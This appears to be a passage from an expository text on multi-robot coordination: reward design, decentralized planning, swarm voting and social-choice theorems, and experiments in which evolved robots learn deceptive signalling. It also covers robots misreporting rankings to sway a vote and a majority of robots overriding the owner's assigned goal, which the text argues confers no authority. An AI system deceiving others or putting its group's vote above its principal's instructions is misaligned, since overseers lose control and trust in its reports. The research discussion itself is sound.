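Robots can also leave a poor equilibrium by occasionally making moves that lower their reward. In log-linear learning, one robot at a time chooses again and picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(reward/τ), where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) shows that under the difference reward, the long-run share of time the group spends in an allocation is proportional to e^(total/τ). In the idle-robot example with τ = 2, the robots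 would spend about 97% of their time in the allocation worth 19. As τ falls towards zero, that share approaches 100%.

The result depends on the difference reward, because the collective objective is also the potential only under that reward. With equal sharing in the crowded-site example, the potential is 15 when both robots are at site A and 14 when they are apart, so at low temperatures random moves would keep bringing them back together. Alignment therefore helps here, but the group may need a long time to benefit. At low temperatures, robots rarely make the reward-lowering move that gets them out of a poor equilibrium, and their batteries may run out first.

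### The 63% guarantee

A designer who wants the worst case to be as good as possible can choose a reward between the two in the examples. Paccagnan and Marden consider rewards that give each robot a share of a site's value, where the share depends only on how many robots are there. The table lists the shares, with the last row calculated from Paccagnan and Marden's formula for very large groups.

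| Reward | Alone | Two robots | Three robots | Four robots | Guarantee in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Equal sharing | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| Best guarantee | 100% | 42% | 25% | 18% | 63% |

The exact figure is 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The reward that achieves it gives robots something for joining a covered site, which gets the idle robot moving. It gives them less than an equal share, so crowds break up sooner. This reward doesn't always produce the best result. In the crowded-site example, each robot would get 4.18 at site A, slightly more than the 4 at site B, so the robots would stay there and the total would remain 10. That is 71% of the best possible total, above the guaranteed 63%.

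The guarantee requires the collective objective to be the total value of the sites covered, with nothing extra for covering a site twice. Each robot must also know how many robots have chosen each site it can reach. All the robots must follow the designed reward and reach an equilibrium in which each has settled on one choice. The designer doesn't need to know the layout of the sites or which robots can reach them.

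When one choice can cover several sites at once, 1 − 1/e is also the most that any fast algorithm can guarantee, even one run by a central planner. But a central planner can do better when each robot covers only one site, because the Hungarian method finds the best allocation.

*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) shows that, for rewards based on this local information, improving the worst equilibrium necessarily makes the best equilibrium worse. Any such reward that always keeps the optimal allocation as an equilibrium can guarantee at most half the optimal value. The robots can have both an optimal equilibrium and a better guarantee if they receive one more piece of information, roughly the value of the best site that nobody is covering.

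Paccagnan and Marden also tested the rewards on a related problem in which each of ten vehicles had an 80% chance of dealing with its target. Over 100,000 random cases, the worst equilibrium was worth 80% of the best value under the optimised reward, 74% under equal sharing and 72% under the difference reward. The guaranteed minimums were 69%, 57% and 56%, respectively.

These guarantees rely on diminishing returns, where each extra robot at a site adds no more than the one before. They get much weaker when robots are worth more together than apart. Suppose each of ten robots can earn 1 at its own site or move to a shared site worth the square of the number of robots there. All ten would earn 100 together at the shared site, but the first to move would still earn only 1, so they may all stay where they are and earn 10 in total. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy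 for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that no reward of this kind can guarantee more than 10% of the best possible total in such problems, whether or not the robots can see one another's choices.

### When robots can't see one another's choices

In covering problems, by contrast, missing information matters a great deal. Singh and Brown show that if even one robot can't observe another's choice, the best possible guarantee falls from about 63% to at most 50%. If *k* out of *n* robots see no other robot's choice, the guarantee is at most the larger of 1/(1 + *k*) and 1/*n*. With three such robots in a group of ten, it is at most 25%, and with ten it is 10%.

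Suppose ten blind robots can each go to a shared site worth 10 in total or to a site of their own worth 9.9. They all go to the shared site and together collect 10 out of a possible 99.1. None of them disobeys, since each maximises the reward it can calculate.

Singh and Brown also prove that when some robots are blind but others can still see their choices, no reward has a better guarantee than the difference reward. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) had reported the same conclusion for blind robots. A designer who expects radio failures therefore has little reason to prefer the reward with the 63% guarantee. If at least one robot in every pair can see the other's choice, the difference reward keeps its guarantee of one half.

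As with full information, typical results are better than the worst case. Seaton and Brown (2021) had found in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* that the worst cases with blind robots are fragile. Wesley and Brown removed communication links from their random problems one at a time, producing about 270,000 versions, and only 3.9% of these had a result at or below half the best value. But some versions had no equilibrium, so the robots kept changing their choices.

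Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, give a procedure for finding the communication links a group needs. It starts from an equilibrium in which every robot strictly prefers its own site. Each robot then has to hear only from robots occupying sites that it could reach and that are worth more than its own. Collins and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, these links make the chosen equilibrium the only one.

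In the idle-robot example, one link from robot 2 to robot 1 is enough to bring the total to 19 from any starting point. Robot 2 can't tell that robot 1 is at site A, so it calculates a reward of 10 for going there and goes. Robot 1 receives this information over the link and moves to site B. The difference reward doesn't guarantee a total this high, even with full communication. However, someone has to calculate the equilibrium beforehand, which requires full knowledge of the sites and of each robot's reach.

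Randomness offers some protection when nobody can predict which links will fail. In an example with 100 agents, Hill and colleagues found a temperature that reduced performance by about 3% while communication worked and improved it by about 10% when communication failed completely. They also proved that no rule for setting the temperature protects every group, because robots with a great many nearly worthless options will scatter among them.

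### Planning a series of actions with partial information

Each robot makes one choice in a covering problem but many in a search, where what it sees along the way should affect what it does next. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein studied this harder problem in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). In their model, the team shares one reward. At every step, each robot makes its own observation and chooses an action, and the actions together change the state of the world with known probabilities. The task is to compute in advance the set of policies that maximizes the team's expected reward over a limited number of steps.

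"The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes" shows that finding the best joint policy for robots that each see only part of the state, over a limited number of steps, is complete for a class called NEXP, even with two robots. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, whereas NP-hardness alone would leave open the possibility of a fast method. The result still holds when the robots' combined observations would reveal the whole state. By contrast, a single planner that sees the whole state at every step can find its best policy quickly.

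The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at each step and gets one yes-or-no reading between steps. Over four steps it can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different histories, so it has 2^15, or 32,768, possible policies. Two such robots have about a billion pairs of policies over four steps and about 8.5 × 10^37 over six. The designer can't pick the best policy for each robot separately, because the right action for one depends on what the other may have seen and done.

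The theorem is a better argument for good radios than for a single planner, and it doesn't show that central command is better than distributed computation. A powerful central computer that works out the policies before the mission faces the same problem, because the robots will still act on separate observations. Communication during the mission removes this problem, because robots that could share every observation instantly and without penalty could act as one decision-maker.

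The theorem rules out a fast method that finds the best policies for every team, but it doesn't predict that any particular team will perform badly. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in 2003 that guaranteeing a result close to the best is just as hard in the worst case. But many real teams have a simpler structure. Goldman and Zilberstein showed in 2004 that if the robots don't affect one another's movements or observations and share only the reward, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. Engineers can also use methods with no guarantee and test them, as Kaminka's group did with its foraging robots.

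### A robot that ignores its reward

All the guarantees so far assume that every robot follows the reward its designer chose. If one does not, the harm depends on what the others can see. In a covering problem with best-response updating, if a robot stays at one site whatever happens, the others can see that the site is taken. Under the difference reward, they still reach at least half of the best total available with that robot where it is. A robot that keeps switching sites at random does more damage because it keeps giving the others reasons to move.

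Robots are more vulnerable when they can't see one another's choices and learn only from their own rewards. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, give the example of wind turbines, each of which measures only its own power but slows the wind for those behind it. They examine an existing learning rule that maximises the sum of the players' rewards when everyone follows it. A "content" player almost always repeats its last action. If its reward changes, it is likely to become "discontent" and choose at random until it is content again, which is most likely when its reward is high. A player that loses out therefore starts to behave erratically and worsens the outcome for everyone, so players can't exploit one another for long.

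One player that doesn't follow the rule can undo this. If it acts at random, all the others end up discontent and choose at random too. A player that always repeats one action can also cause a loss, even if that action is part of the best outcome. In one of Shah and Marden's two-player games, the players earn 0.5 each by cooperating. If one of them always cooperates, the other learns to exploit it and earns 0.8 while the cooperator gets nothing. The total falls from 1 to 0.8 because the cooperator never reacts.

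Shah and Marden prove that no other rule based only on a player's own actions and rewards can solve this problem in every game of the type they study. Their argument uses two three-player games in which one player is stuck on a single action. In both games, a second player earns 0 from action A and 0.1 from action B. Its choice of A gives the third player 0.9 in the first game and nothing in the second. The second player should therefore choose A in the first game and B in the second, but it receives the same rewards in both, so it cannot tell from them which game it is playing, though a message from the third player would be enough.

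A player can also depart from the rule for its own benefit. The rule contains a number that controls how strongly a player's reward affects its chance of becoming content. If one player sets that number four times as high as the others, the group ends up maximising a total in which that player's reward counts four times. Shah and Marden prove that for every rule of this kind that maximises the group's total, there is some game in which a player gains by switching to a different rule.

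## Choosing a goal by vote

Auctions and turn-taking spread robots over different tasks, but sometimes all the robots have to do the same thing, for example when a swarm moves its base and can only have one. They can then decide what to do by voting.

A vote can be about a fact or about an objective. Suppose eleven robots have to choose between two sites for a new base, and their owner wants the drier one. Which site is drier is a matter of fact, and voting can combine the robots' readings. Suppose instead that the robots vote on whether to survey the area or deliver supplies. They may know the same facts and still rank the two goals differently, because they have different rewards or different owners. No reading would show which ranking is right. Almost all robot experiments deal with matters of fact, so a voting rule that does well in them may not be a good way to choose an objective.

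### From exploring to agreeing

Researchers call the factual version the best-of-n problem, the task of getting a swarm to agree on the best of n options. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?*, counts a decision as made when a large majority of the robots share an opinion. The designer defines each option's quality and cost. For a base, the quality might be the floor area and the cost the distance. Valentini notes that if the largest site is also the farthest away, the choice is a trade-off with no single best option. Unless someone specifies how much extra travel a larger floor is worth, the robots' vote also settles that part of the objective.

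Each robot starts with an opinion about which option is best. It visits that option, measures its quality and returns to a meeting place, where it signals its opinion to nearby robots for a time proportional to the quality it measured. Before leaving, it applies a decision rule to the opinions it has received. It then visits the option it favours, even if it has been there before, because repeated visits reduce the effect of bad readings.

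A group of robots can choose the better of two options without any robot comparing them, if those that favour the better one signal for longer. In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016), robots chose between two sites, one twice as good as the other. A visit took about 6 minutes. Robots that favoured the better site then signalled for 8.4 minutes on average, and the others signalled for 4.2. If 50 robots favour each site, about 29 are signalling for the better one at any moment and 20 for the worse one, so a listening robot hears the better site named 59% of the time.

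In the voter model, the simplest decision rule, a robot copies the opinion of one neighbour chosen at random. Under the majority rule, it adopts the most common opinion among its neighbours and itself. Under cross-inhibition, which engineers took from honeybees choosing a nest, a robot that hears a rival opinion becomes undecided and stops signalling. An undecided robot adopts the next opinion it hears.

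The rules differ in how they affect an existing lead. Suppose 60 robots favour A and 40 favour B, and all signal for the same length of time.

| Rule | Expected switches from B to A | Expected switches from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | 24 | 24 |
| Majority of three, counting itself | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| Cross-inhibition, after two messages | 14.4 | 9.6 |

Copying leaves the lead unchanged on average, so the lead can grow only because robots signal longer for the better option. Under the other two rules, a robot switches only if both messages it hears favour the rival option. The chance is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% for a supporter of B and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% for a supporter of A, so A's lead grows. These rules are therefore faster, but they also amplify an early lead for the wrong option.

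### One hundred Kilobots

In 2016, Valentini and colleagues tested the majority rule on 100 Kilobots, robots 3.3 centimetres across that move using vibrating motors. Half of the robots started out favouring one site and half favoured the other. All 20 runs ended with a broad majority for the better site, but the robots almost never all agreed because of flat batteries and stuck motors.

When each robot could count at most five opinions, including its own, the swarm reached 90% agreement after 66 to 80 minutes. When each could count up to 25, though in practice it counted about nine, agreement took 55 to 69 minutes. In a simulation of the same task, the majority rule was 1.89 times as fast as copying one neighbour and equally accurate. For two sites of nearly equal quality, it was up to 20 times as fast. But if fewer than half of the robots favoured the better site at the start, copying was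 usually more accurate. Counting more neighbours made decisions faster but less accurate.

Beacons at each site signaled its quality to the robots in these experiments, which made judging the sites easy. But the robots took about three times as long as the equations predicted, perhaps because they didn't mix thoroughly. If the supporters of each site stay on their own side of the meeting place, they mostly hear from robots that already agree with them, and in an extreme case the swarm remains split.

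### Why a majority can be right more often than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the basic argument for voting on facts in 1785. Suppose each of 11 robots is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and each votes once according to its own reading. The majority is right if at least six robots are right. Adding up the probabilities of exactly six, seven and so on up to eleven gives

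13.2% + 22.0% + 25.7% + 20.0% + 9.3% + 2.0% = 92.2%

Suppose three of the eleven robots are stubborn, meaning they never change their vote, and all three vote wrongly. A correct majority then requires at least six of the eight ordinary robots to be right. The probability of that is 55%, so the owner would do better to ask one ordinary robot, which is more likely to be right.

A larger group would help only if fewer than about 29% of its robots are stubborn. Suppose 30% are stubborn and, on average, 70% of the others vote correctly. Correct votes then average 49% of the total, and adding robots in the same proportions makes the wrong result more likely. The three stubborn robots in the example are 27% of the group, so a larger group with the same mix would eventually do better, but the improvement would be slow.

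Correlated sensing does similar damage without any stubborn robots. Suppose every robot is right 80% of the time in good light and 40% in glare, and there is glare on a quarter of days. Each robot is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of 11 is right 99% of the time in good light and only 25% in glare, which averages 80%, compared with 92% if the robots' errors were independent. Adding more robots would lower this average towards 75%, because a very large group would almost always be right in good light and wrong in glare.

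Clustered surroundings are another source of correlation. In *Discrete Collective Estimation in Swarm Robotics with Ranked Voting Systems*, Shan, Heck and Mostaghim (2021) had 20 simulated robots estimate how much of a tiled floor was black. All four decision rules they tested performed worse when the black tiles lay in blocks than when they were scattered. A robot crossing a block gets a run of identical readings, so it learns less about the whole floor than it would from the same number of readings from scattered tiles.

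### When robots share beliefs as well as votes

Communication can make robots' errors correlated even if their original readings were independent. *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems* (Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 robots that had to find the safer of two areas. Hazardous events happened at random, on average once every 20,000 time steps in the safer area. In the other area, they happened on average once every 10,000 steps in an easy version of the task and once every 15,000 in a difficult one.

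For each area, each robot recorded the number of events it had seen and the total waiting time. From these it calculated a Bayesian estimate and its uncertainty. It formed an opinion only when the uncertainty ranges for the two areas no longer overlapped. The more certain it was, the longer it signalled, and a majority vote decided which area it visited next.

In 64 runs per set-up, the robots that shared only opinions always reached the correct consensus, taking about 1.9 million steps on average in the easy version. In another set-up, the robots also shared their two numbers, and each robot averaged its neighbours' values with its own. In most of these runs, every robot had an opinion after about 400,000 steps, compared with 1.5 million when the numbers weren't shared. But the swarm sometimes agreed on the more dangerous area. Aguirre and colleagues explain that robots recruited by a neighbour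 then spread both its opinion and the belief behind it, so a few misleading early observations could influence everyone. In terms of the jury calculation, the robots cast 50 votes based on far fewer than 50 independent readings.

Robots that never communicated also always made the right decision eventually, but they took longer and, in the easy version, encountered more hazards. Sharing opinions but not beliefs seems safer when a wrong decision would have serious consequences. The simulation left out sensor noise, lost messages and damage from the hazards, so it can't show how large the advantage would be for real robots.

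### Stubborn robots in a swarm that keeps voting

Robots in a swarm hear from each other many times, so a stubborn robot has more influence than its single vote in the jury calculation. If the robots simply copy neighbours and all signal for the same length of time, one stubborn robot eventually converts the whole swarm, because the others can copy it but it never copies them.

Allowing robots to be undecided offers some protection against malfunctioning ones. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017) describes a test with 400 Kilobots, of which about 10% malfunctioned and picked opinions at random. Under a rule much like cross-inhibition, all the working robots agreed on the better option in just over four minutes. Copying one neighbour was quicker, but on average less than 90% agreed.

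Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) made a more general comparison in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*. In some updates, their robots get information that doesn't represent their peers' opinions. It may come from a stubborn robot, a message that an intruder has altered, or the robot's own observation of its surroundings. All three sources have the same effect in the equations, so the main quantity is the share of updates they affect.

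When robots copied one neighbour, a stable majority formed only if few of their updates were based on outside information. The limit was about 5% of all updates when the worse option had 92% of the better one's quality, and about 10% when it had 82%. Above these limits the swarm stayed almost evenly split, even though the outside information slightly favoured the better option. Because copying one neighbour doesn't increase an option's lead, even rare outside influences can gradually pull the swarm towards their own mixture of opinions.

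Cross-inhibition still produced a clear majority when these updates made up about 40% of the total, or 17% if the affected robots switched sides at once instead of becoming undecided first. The majority sometimes favored the worse option, though less often in larger swarms. A moderate amount of outside influence also made this mistake less likely, because it made the wrong consensus unstable while the right one survived. With five options, cross-inhibition failed at lower levels of outside influence than with two.

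Zakir and colleagues ran 24 experiments with 50 real Kilobots, and the results followed the predicted trends. The outside influence in these experiments came from coloured floor tiles that the robots sensed. The conclusions about stubborn robots and altered messages therefore depend on equations that treat all these sources of influence alike, and Zakir and colleagues warn that this may hide differences in small or spread-out swarms. For example, stubborn robots that all gathered near the charging station might constantly influence some neighbours but never reach others.

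### A majority that goes round in circles

Voting on a goal has a problem that better sensors can't fix. Suppose three robots must adopt one goal, and they rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Survey | Deliver | Recharge |
| Robot B | Deliver | Recharge | Survey |
| Robot C | Recharge | Survey | Deliver |

Robots A and C prefer surveying to delivering, so surveying wins that vote two to one. A and B prefer delivering to recharging, so delivering beats recharging by the same margin. But B and C prefer recharging to surveying, so recharging beats surveying two to one. Whichever goal the robots adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

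If the robots first vote between two goals and then vote between the winner and the third, the goal added last always wins, so the programmer who sets the order chooses the goal. For example, if the first vote is between surveying and delivering, surveying wins and then loses to recharging. If the first vote is between recharging and delivering, delivering wins and then loses to surveying.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of counting rankings avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that turn the rankings of a finite group of voters into a group ranking of at least three options. The rule must produce a consistent group ranking, without cycles, from any combination of voters' rankings. If all voters prefer one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how the voters order those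 two. The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranking follows one voter's preferences whatever the others want.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a related theorem about rules that only pick a winner. It applies when voters may submit any ranking, at least three options can win, and chance plays no part. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets its favourite among the options that can win, or some voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

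Under the Borda count, a robot can sometimes change the collective's goal by misreporting its preferences. With three options, each ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. Suppose two robots rank the goals survey, deliver, recharge, and a third ranks them deliver, survey, recharge. Surveying wins by 8 points to 7. If the third robot falsely ranks surveying last, surveying and delivering tie at 7 points each. If ties go to the goal that comes first in the alphabet, delivering wins, even though two of the three robots ranked surveying first.

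### Which conditions a designer can give up

The theorems are less of an obstacle for robots than for citizens, since a designer can change the voters. The most useful condition to drop is that the rule must accept any combination of rankings. Suppose five robots have to agree on how far from base to patrol. Their ideal distances are 10, 20, 30, 80 and 200 metres, and each prefers distances closer to its ideal. The middle value, 30 metres, then beats every other distance in a majority vote, so there is no cycle. No robot can gain by lying about its ideal either. If the robot that wants 200 metres claims to want 500, the middle value stays the same, whereas a rule that took the average would move from 68 to 128 metres. But this doesn't help with the three robots in the cycle. Each of their goals is some robot's last choice, so the goals can't be arranged along a line where every robot prefers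 goals closer to its favourite.

A designer can also let the order of two options depend on a third, as the Borda count does, but then the choice of options affects the result. Suppose three robots prefer surveying to delivering and two prefer delivering. With only these goals on the ballot, surveying wins by 8 points to 7. Suppose recharging is then added, and the first three robots rank it last while the other two rank it between delivering and surveying. Delivering now wins by 12 points to 11, although every robot still ranks surveying and delivering in the same order.

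Rankings also leave out how much a robot prefers one goal to another. Robots from one maker could report, say, how many minutes of useful work they expect from each goal, and the group could add up the minutes. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover this method because it concerns rankings. However, robots from competing firms would still have an incentive to exaggerate their figures.

If the group draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, no robot can gain by lying about its preferences. But if one robot in a group of eleven ranks first a goal that the other ten rank last, the group has a one-in-eleven chance of adopting that goal.

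The designer of an ordinary fleet may not mind a dictatorship, since the robots serve their owner and have no claim to an equal say. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, like false bidding in an auction, becomes a practical concern when the robots have different owners. It may also matter if robots learn how to vote from their individual rewards, because they might learn to submit false rankings without anyone intending it.

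### Ranked ballots in swarms

The experiments with ranked ballots are encouraging, but the robots voted on facts rather than goals. In Shan and colleagues' test, the robots had to pick the share of black tiles from ten values (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%). Each robot ranked the values by how well they fitted its own readings, with its current choice first, and combined its ballot with those of a few neighbours. The runs with scattered tiles covered five shares of black, each repeated 20 times.

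The Borda count did better than the other rules except when the robots had to decide very quickly, and it reached zero error much sooner. A simple count of first choices often did worst. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, was only sometimes better than the simpler methods. Political elections usually have many more voters than candidates, but here each robot counted only a handful of ballots on ten options, so several options had no first choices. The rule then eliminated one of these at random, even if it was the right answer.

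Ranked ballots give better results than votes for a single option, but they need longer messages because each robot has to send its whole ranking. A ranking is still shorter than a full list of estimates. It also limits the damage from a faulty robot, because even a very wrong estimate can only move an option to the top or bottom of one ballot.

Some tasks require robots to rank all the options. *Collective preference learning in the best-of-n problem* points out that robots usually discard what they learn about every option except the best. That information would be useful if the best site had no room. *Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2026) describes 8 robots that rank 40 patrol points by how serious the signals there seem to be. According to its review of earlier work, the Borda count handles sensor noise and large swarms better than a method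 that merges the robots' beliefs, but it takes longer and leaves their final rankings more scattered.

In all these tasks, the robots' rankings differ because their readings differ, and better readings would make the rankings more similar. The results don't show how well a voting rule would work for robots with different goals.

### Control of the ballot

Someone has to decide what the robots can vote for. In *ROS2swarm* (2024), a software package that includes the majority rule and the voter model, a vote consists of the robot's identifier and a whole number. The number 2 means "deliver" only if a programmer has given it that meaning, and a robot can't propose a goal that has no number. The list of options can also exclude the right answer to a factual question. If exactly half of the floor had been black, Shan and colleagues' robots could have chosen 45% or 55% but not 50%.

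Whoever writes the ballot can influence the result without changing any votes, for example by setting the order of votes when preferences form a cycle, or by adding recharging as an option in a Borda count. A swarm said to have "chosen its own goal" may therefore have been influenced by the person who listed the options. The number of options also matters. Shan and Mostaghim found in 2024 that dividing an estimate into finer options made their swarms' decisions worse on every measure they used.

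### What the outvoted robots have to do

In a vote on facts, the outvoted robots adopt the majority's opinion. Valentini warns that robots that don't may get lost when the rest of the swarm moves. Some designers keep a minority that disagrees, because it continues to check the other options and can discover that one has improved.

Losing a vote on objectives doesn't change a robot's ranking of them, because the vote gives it no new information that would do so. The robot then has to work for a goal it ranks lower, which may give its owner a reason to withdraw it. Before holding a vote, a designer should check whether the robots need a common goal. If one robot's battery is low, it can recharge while the others make deliveries. The robots only have to agree when the work requires all of them, as when three robots carry one long beam.

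A tied vote can leave the robots waiting indefinitely. Cross-inhibition usually breaks a tie between two equally good sites, and it doesn't matter much which one the robots choose. Zakir and colleagues suggest that honeybees may have evolved their inhibitory signal to keep a swarm from splitting, while ants can do without one, possibly because a divided colony can reunite days later. By the same reasoning, designers should favour a decisive rule more strongly when a split would do more harm. But if robots are evenly divided over what to work for, a decisive rule lets chance pick the objective. Shan and colleagues stopped any run in which the robots had not agreed after 20 minutes and counted it as a failure. A working fleet needs a default instead, such as continuing with its current goal until the owner decides.

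### Can a majority replace the owner's goal?

Suppose the owner has told eleven robots to deliver supplies, and they vote six to five to survey the area instead. The vote gives them no authority to do so. The owner didn't ask for their preferences, and the six may simply receive a higher reward for surveying. If they voted to survey because the road is blocked, the robots should report that to the owner rather than act on the vote. The voting experiments don't test this case, because their designers fixed the objective and let the robots decide only which option served it best.

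The best argument for letting robots change the goal is that the owner may be out of reach. Robots at a disaster site could lose their radio link just as a blocked road makes their original task impossible, and continuing to attempt it would help nobody. But the owner can prepare for this by listing fallback goals and the conditions for each, such as "if the road is blocked, survey the area". The robots then only have to vote on a factual question, such as whether the road is blocked.

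The jury calculation applies to that vote too. With three stubborn robots that always report a blocked road, the group of eleven would abandon a passable route 45% of the time. The owner can reduce the harm by choosing fallback goals that are easy to reverse and by requiring more than a simple majority to give up the original goal. If at least eight of the eleven must agree, the group would abandon a passable route only when at least five of the eight ordinary robots also report it blocked, which would happen about 6% of the time. But if the road really is blocked, a group of eleven ordinary robots would reach eight votes only 57% of the time.

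## Robots with interests of their own

A robot has a conflict of interest with its collective when the action that is best for the robot or its owner is not the best one for the collective objective. Unlike a robot with a badly designed reward, it isn't making a mistake its owner would want to correct.

Such conflicts arise most obviously when robots have different owners. They can also arise when a robot has committed its next hour to a team and is then offered a more valuable job elsewhere. Robots whose goals otherwise match can still conflict over scarce energy. For example, a search party may need one robot to stay on a ridge as a radio relay until its battery is empty. All the owners want the relay, but each would rather have another owner's robot stranded. If one owner had sent all the robots, the team's objective would simply include the effort of retrieving the relay.

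Conflict can also arise because robots evolved or learned under a rule that favours the individual. Biologists have used robots to study this kind of conflict because they can simulate hundreds of generations and control exactly which robots benefit from each act.

### Robots that evolved to hide their food

In these experiments, a string of numbers called the genome sets the connections in the small neural network that controls a robot. Experimenters copy the genomes of successful robots into the next generation with random changes, so traits that lead to more copies become common. A robot's "interest" here means only the number of copies its genome gets, and robots can evolve to serve that interest without having intentions.

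In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. Each robot gained points while it was at a food source and lost points while it was at a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots could switch on a blue light that others could see. Helping others find the food could reduce a robot's own score, because only eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away.

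The robots in a colony were either identical or unrelated, and the experimenters bred either from the best individual robots or from all the robots in the best colonies. In three of the four combinations, colonies did better with blue lights than without them, because the robots evolved to mark the food or the poison. When the robots were identical and whole colonies competed, robots in 12 of the 20 repetitions ended up marking the food and scored 260 on average. In the other eight, they marked the poison and scored 197. None of these 20 populations changed its signal in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed alone would have confused the others. The eight populations that marked the poison therefore kept the lower-scoring signal.

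Unrelated robots that competed as individuals did worse when they could emit light than when they could not. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 repetitions robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues call this deception. They suggest that the robots flashed at random at first, and that most of the blue light came from the food because successful robots gathered there. In their account, robots evolved to follow the light, and flashing elsewhere then drew competitors away from the food.

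Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this history more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. When they forced unrelated robots to flash at random, the robots became attracted to blue light after nine generations. When flashing could evolve, the light gave the most information about the direction of the food in generation 16, and the amount of information then fell steeply until about generation 46. Soon afterwards, robots were flashing less near the food than anywhere else. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never flashed there.

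But 11.2% of the robots still flashed more than half the time near the food. As the light became less informative, other robots followed it less, so a robot lost less by flashing near the food, and selection against flashing weakened. Crowding also limited how well the robots could hide the food. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth, flashing near the food fell by a third, but more robots gathered there and the light remained just as informative. The conflict of interest made the signal much less useful but did not eliminate its value.

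Breeding from whole colonies makes a robot's success depend on the group's, and it stopped unrelated robots from evolving deceptive signals. Among colonies without lights, however, breeding unrelated robots this way produced the worst foragers. Floreano and colleagues attributed the differences to how efficiently selection worked. Presumably the poor foragers in a good colony reproduced along with the good ones, which is the evolutionary version of the noise in a team reward.

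### When helping spreads

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a condition for the spread of altruism, meaning acts that help others at a cost to the individual. An altruistic act spreads if

*rb* − *c* > 0

where *c* is the cost to the individual, *b* is the benefit to the others, and *r* is relatedness, which measures how much more alike the individual and those it helps are, genetically, than two random members of the population.

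*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) describes simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall in groups of eight. A robot could keep the reward for an item or have a different reward split equally among the other seven. Suppose an item is worth 1 if kept and 4 if shared, so each of the others gets about 0.57. If six robots in a group are identical and the other two differ from them and from each other, each of the six has five copies among its seven companions, and the other two have none. Averaged over all eight robots, the chance that a companion is a copy is 30/56, or about 0.54. Sharing therefore brings a robot's genome an average of 30/56 × 4, or about 2.14, compared with 1 for keeping the item.

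| Group of eight | Relatedness | *rb* − *c* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 3 | Sharing spreads |
| Six identical, two different | 0.54 | 1.14 | Sharing spreads |
| Two sets of three and a pair | 0.25 | 0 | No pressure either way |
| All unrelated | 0 | −1 | Sharing dies out |

Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but individual populations drifted to very different levels of sharing.

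The result is stronger than it may seem, because derivations of the rule usually assume that each mutation has only a small effect. In these robots, over 40% of the medium-sized mutations tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. However, Waibel and colleagues chose fixed costs and benefits, and the value of sharing an item didn't depend on whether other robots shared too. At a crowded doorway, the value of backing off probably would depend on what other robots do, since a robot that backs off may achieve little if the next one pushes in.

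When all the robots are identical, *r* is 1 and the condition becomes *b* > *c*, so helping spreads exactly when the group gains from it. A designer who copies one controller into every robot and scores the whole group therefore avoids this kind of conflict. Identical software alone doesn't prevent conflict. Two firms' robots could run the same program, "maximise my owner's deliveries", and still compete, because neither firm earns anything from the other's success.

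In other experiments too, related robots cooperated more than unrelated ones. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten robots that could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A large token earned every robot 1 point, 10 in all, while a small one earned 1 point for its pusher alone. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens and related robots worked together on the large ones. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots worked in pairs and had no memory, so they couldn't repay help. Robots paired with copies of themselves helped often, while robots with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by accident.

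The same pressures can affect robots after deployment. In some swarms, robots learn by copying parts of their neighbours' controllers while they work, so these parts compete to spread through the swarm. Cazenille and colleagues report that such robots may lower their own chance of survival to help robots they exchange information with. They argue that relatedness can partly compensate for a misaligned reward, but that learned signals can become less useful when the robots compete.

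### One self-interested learner in a cooperative team

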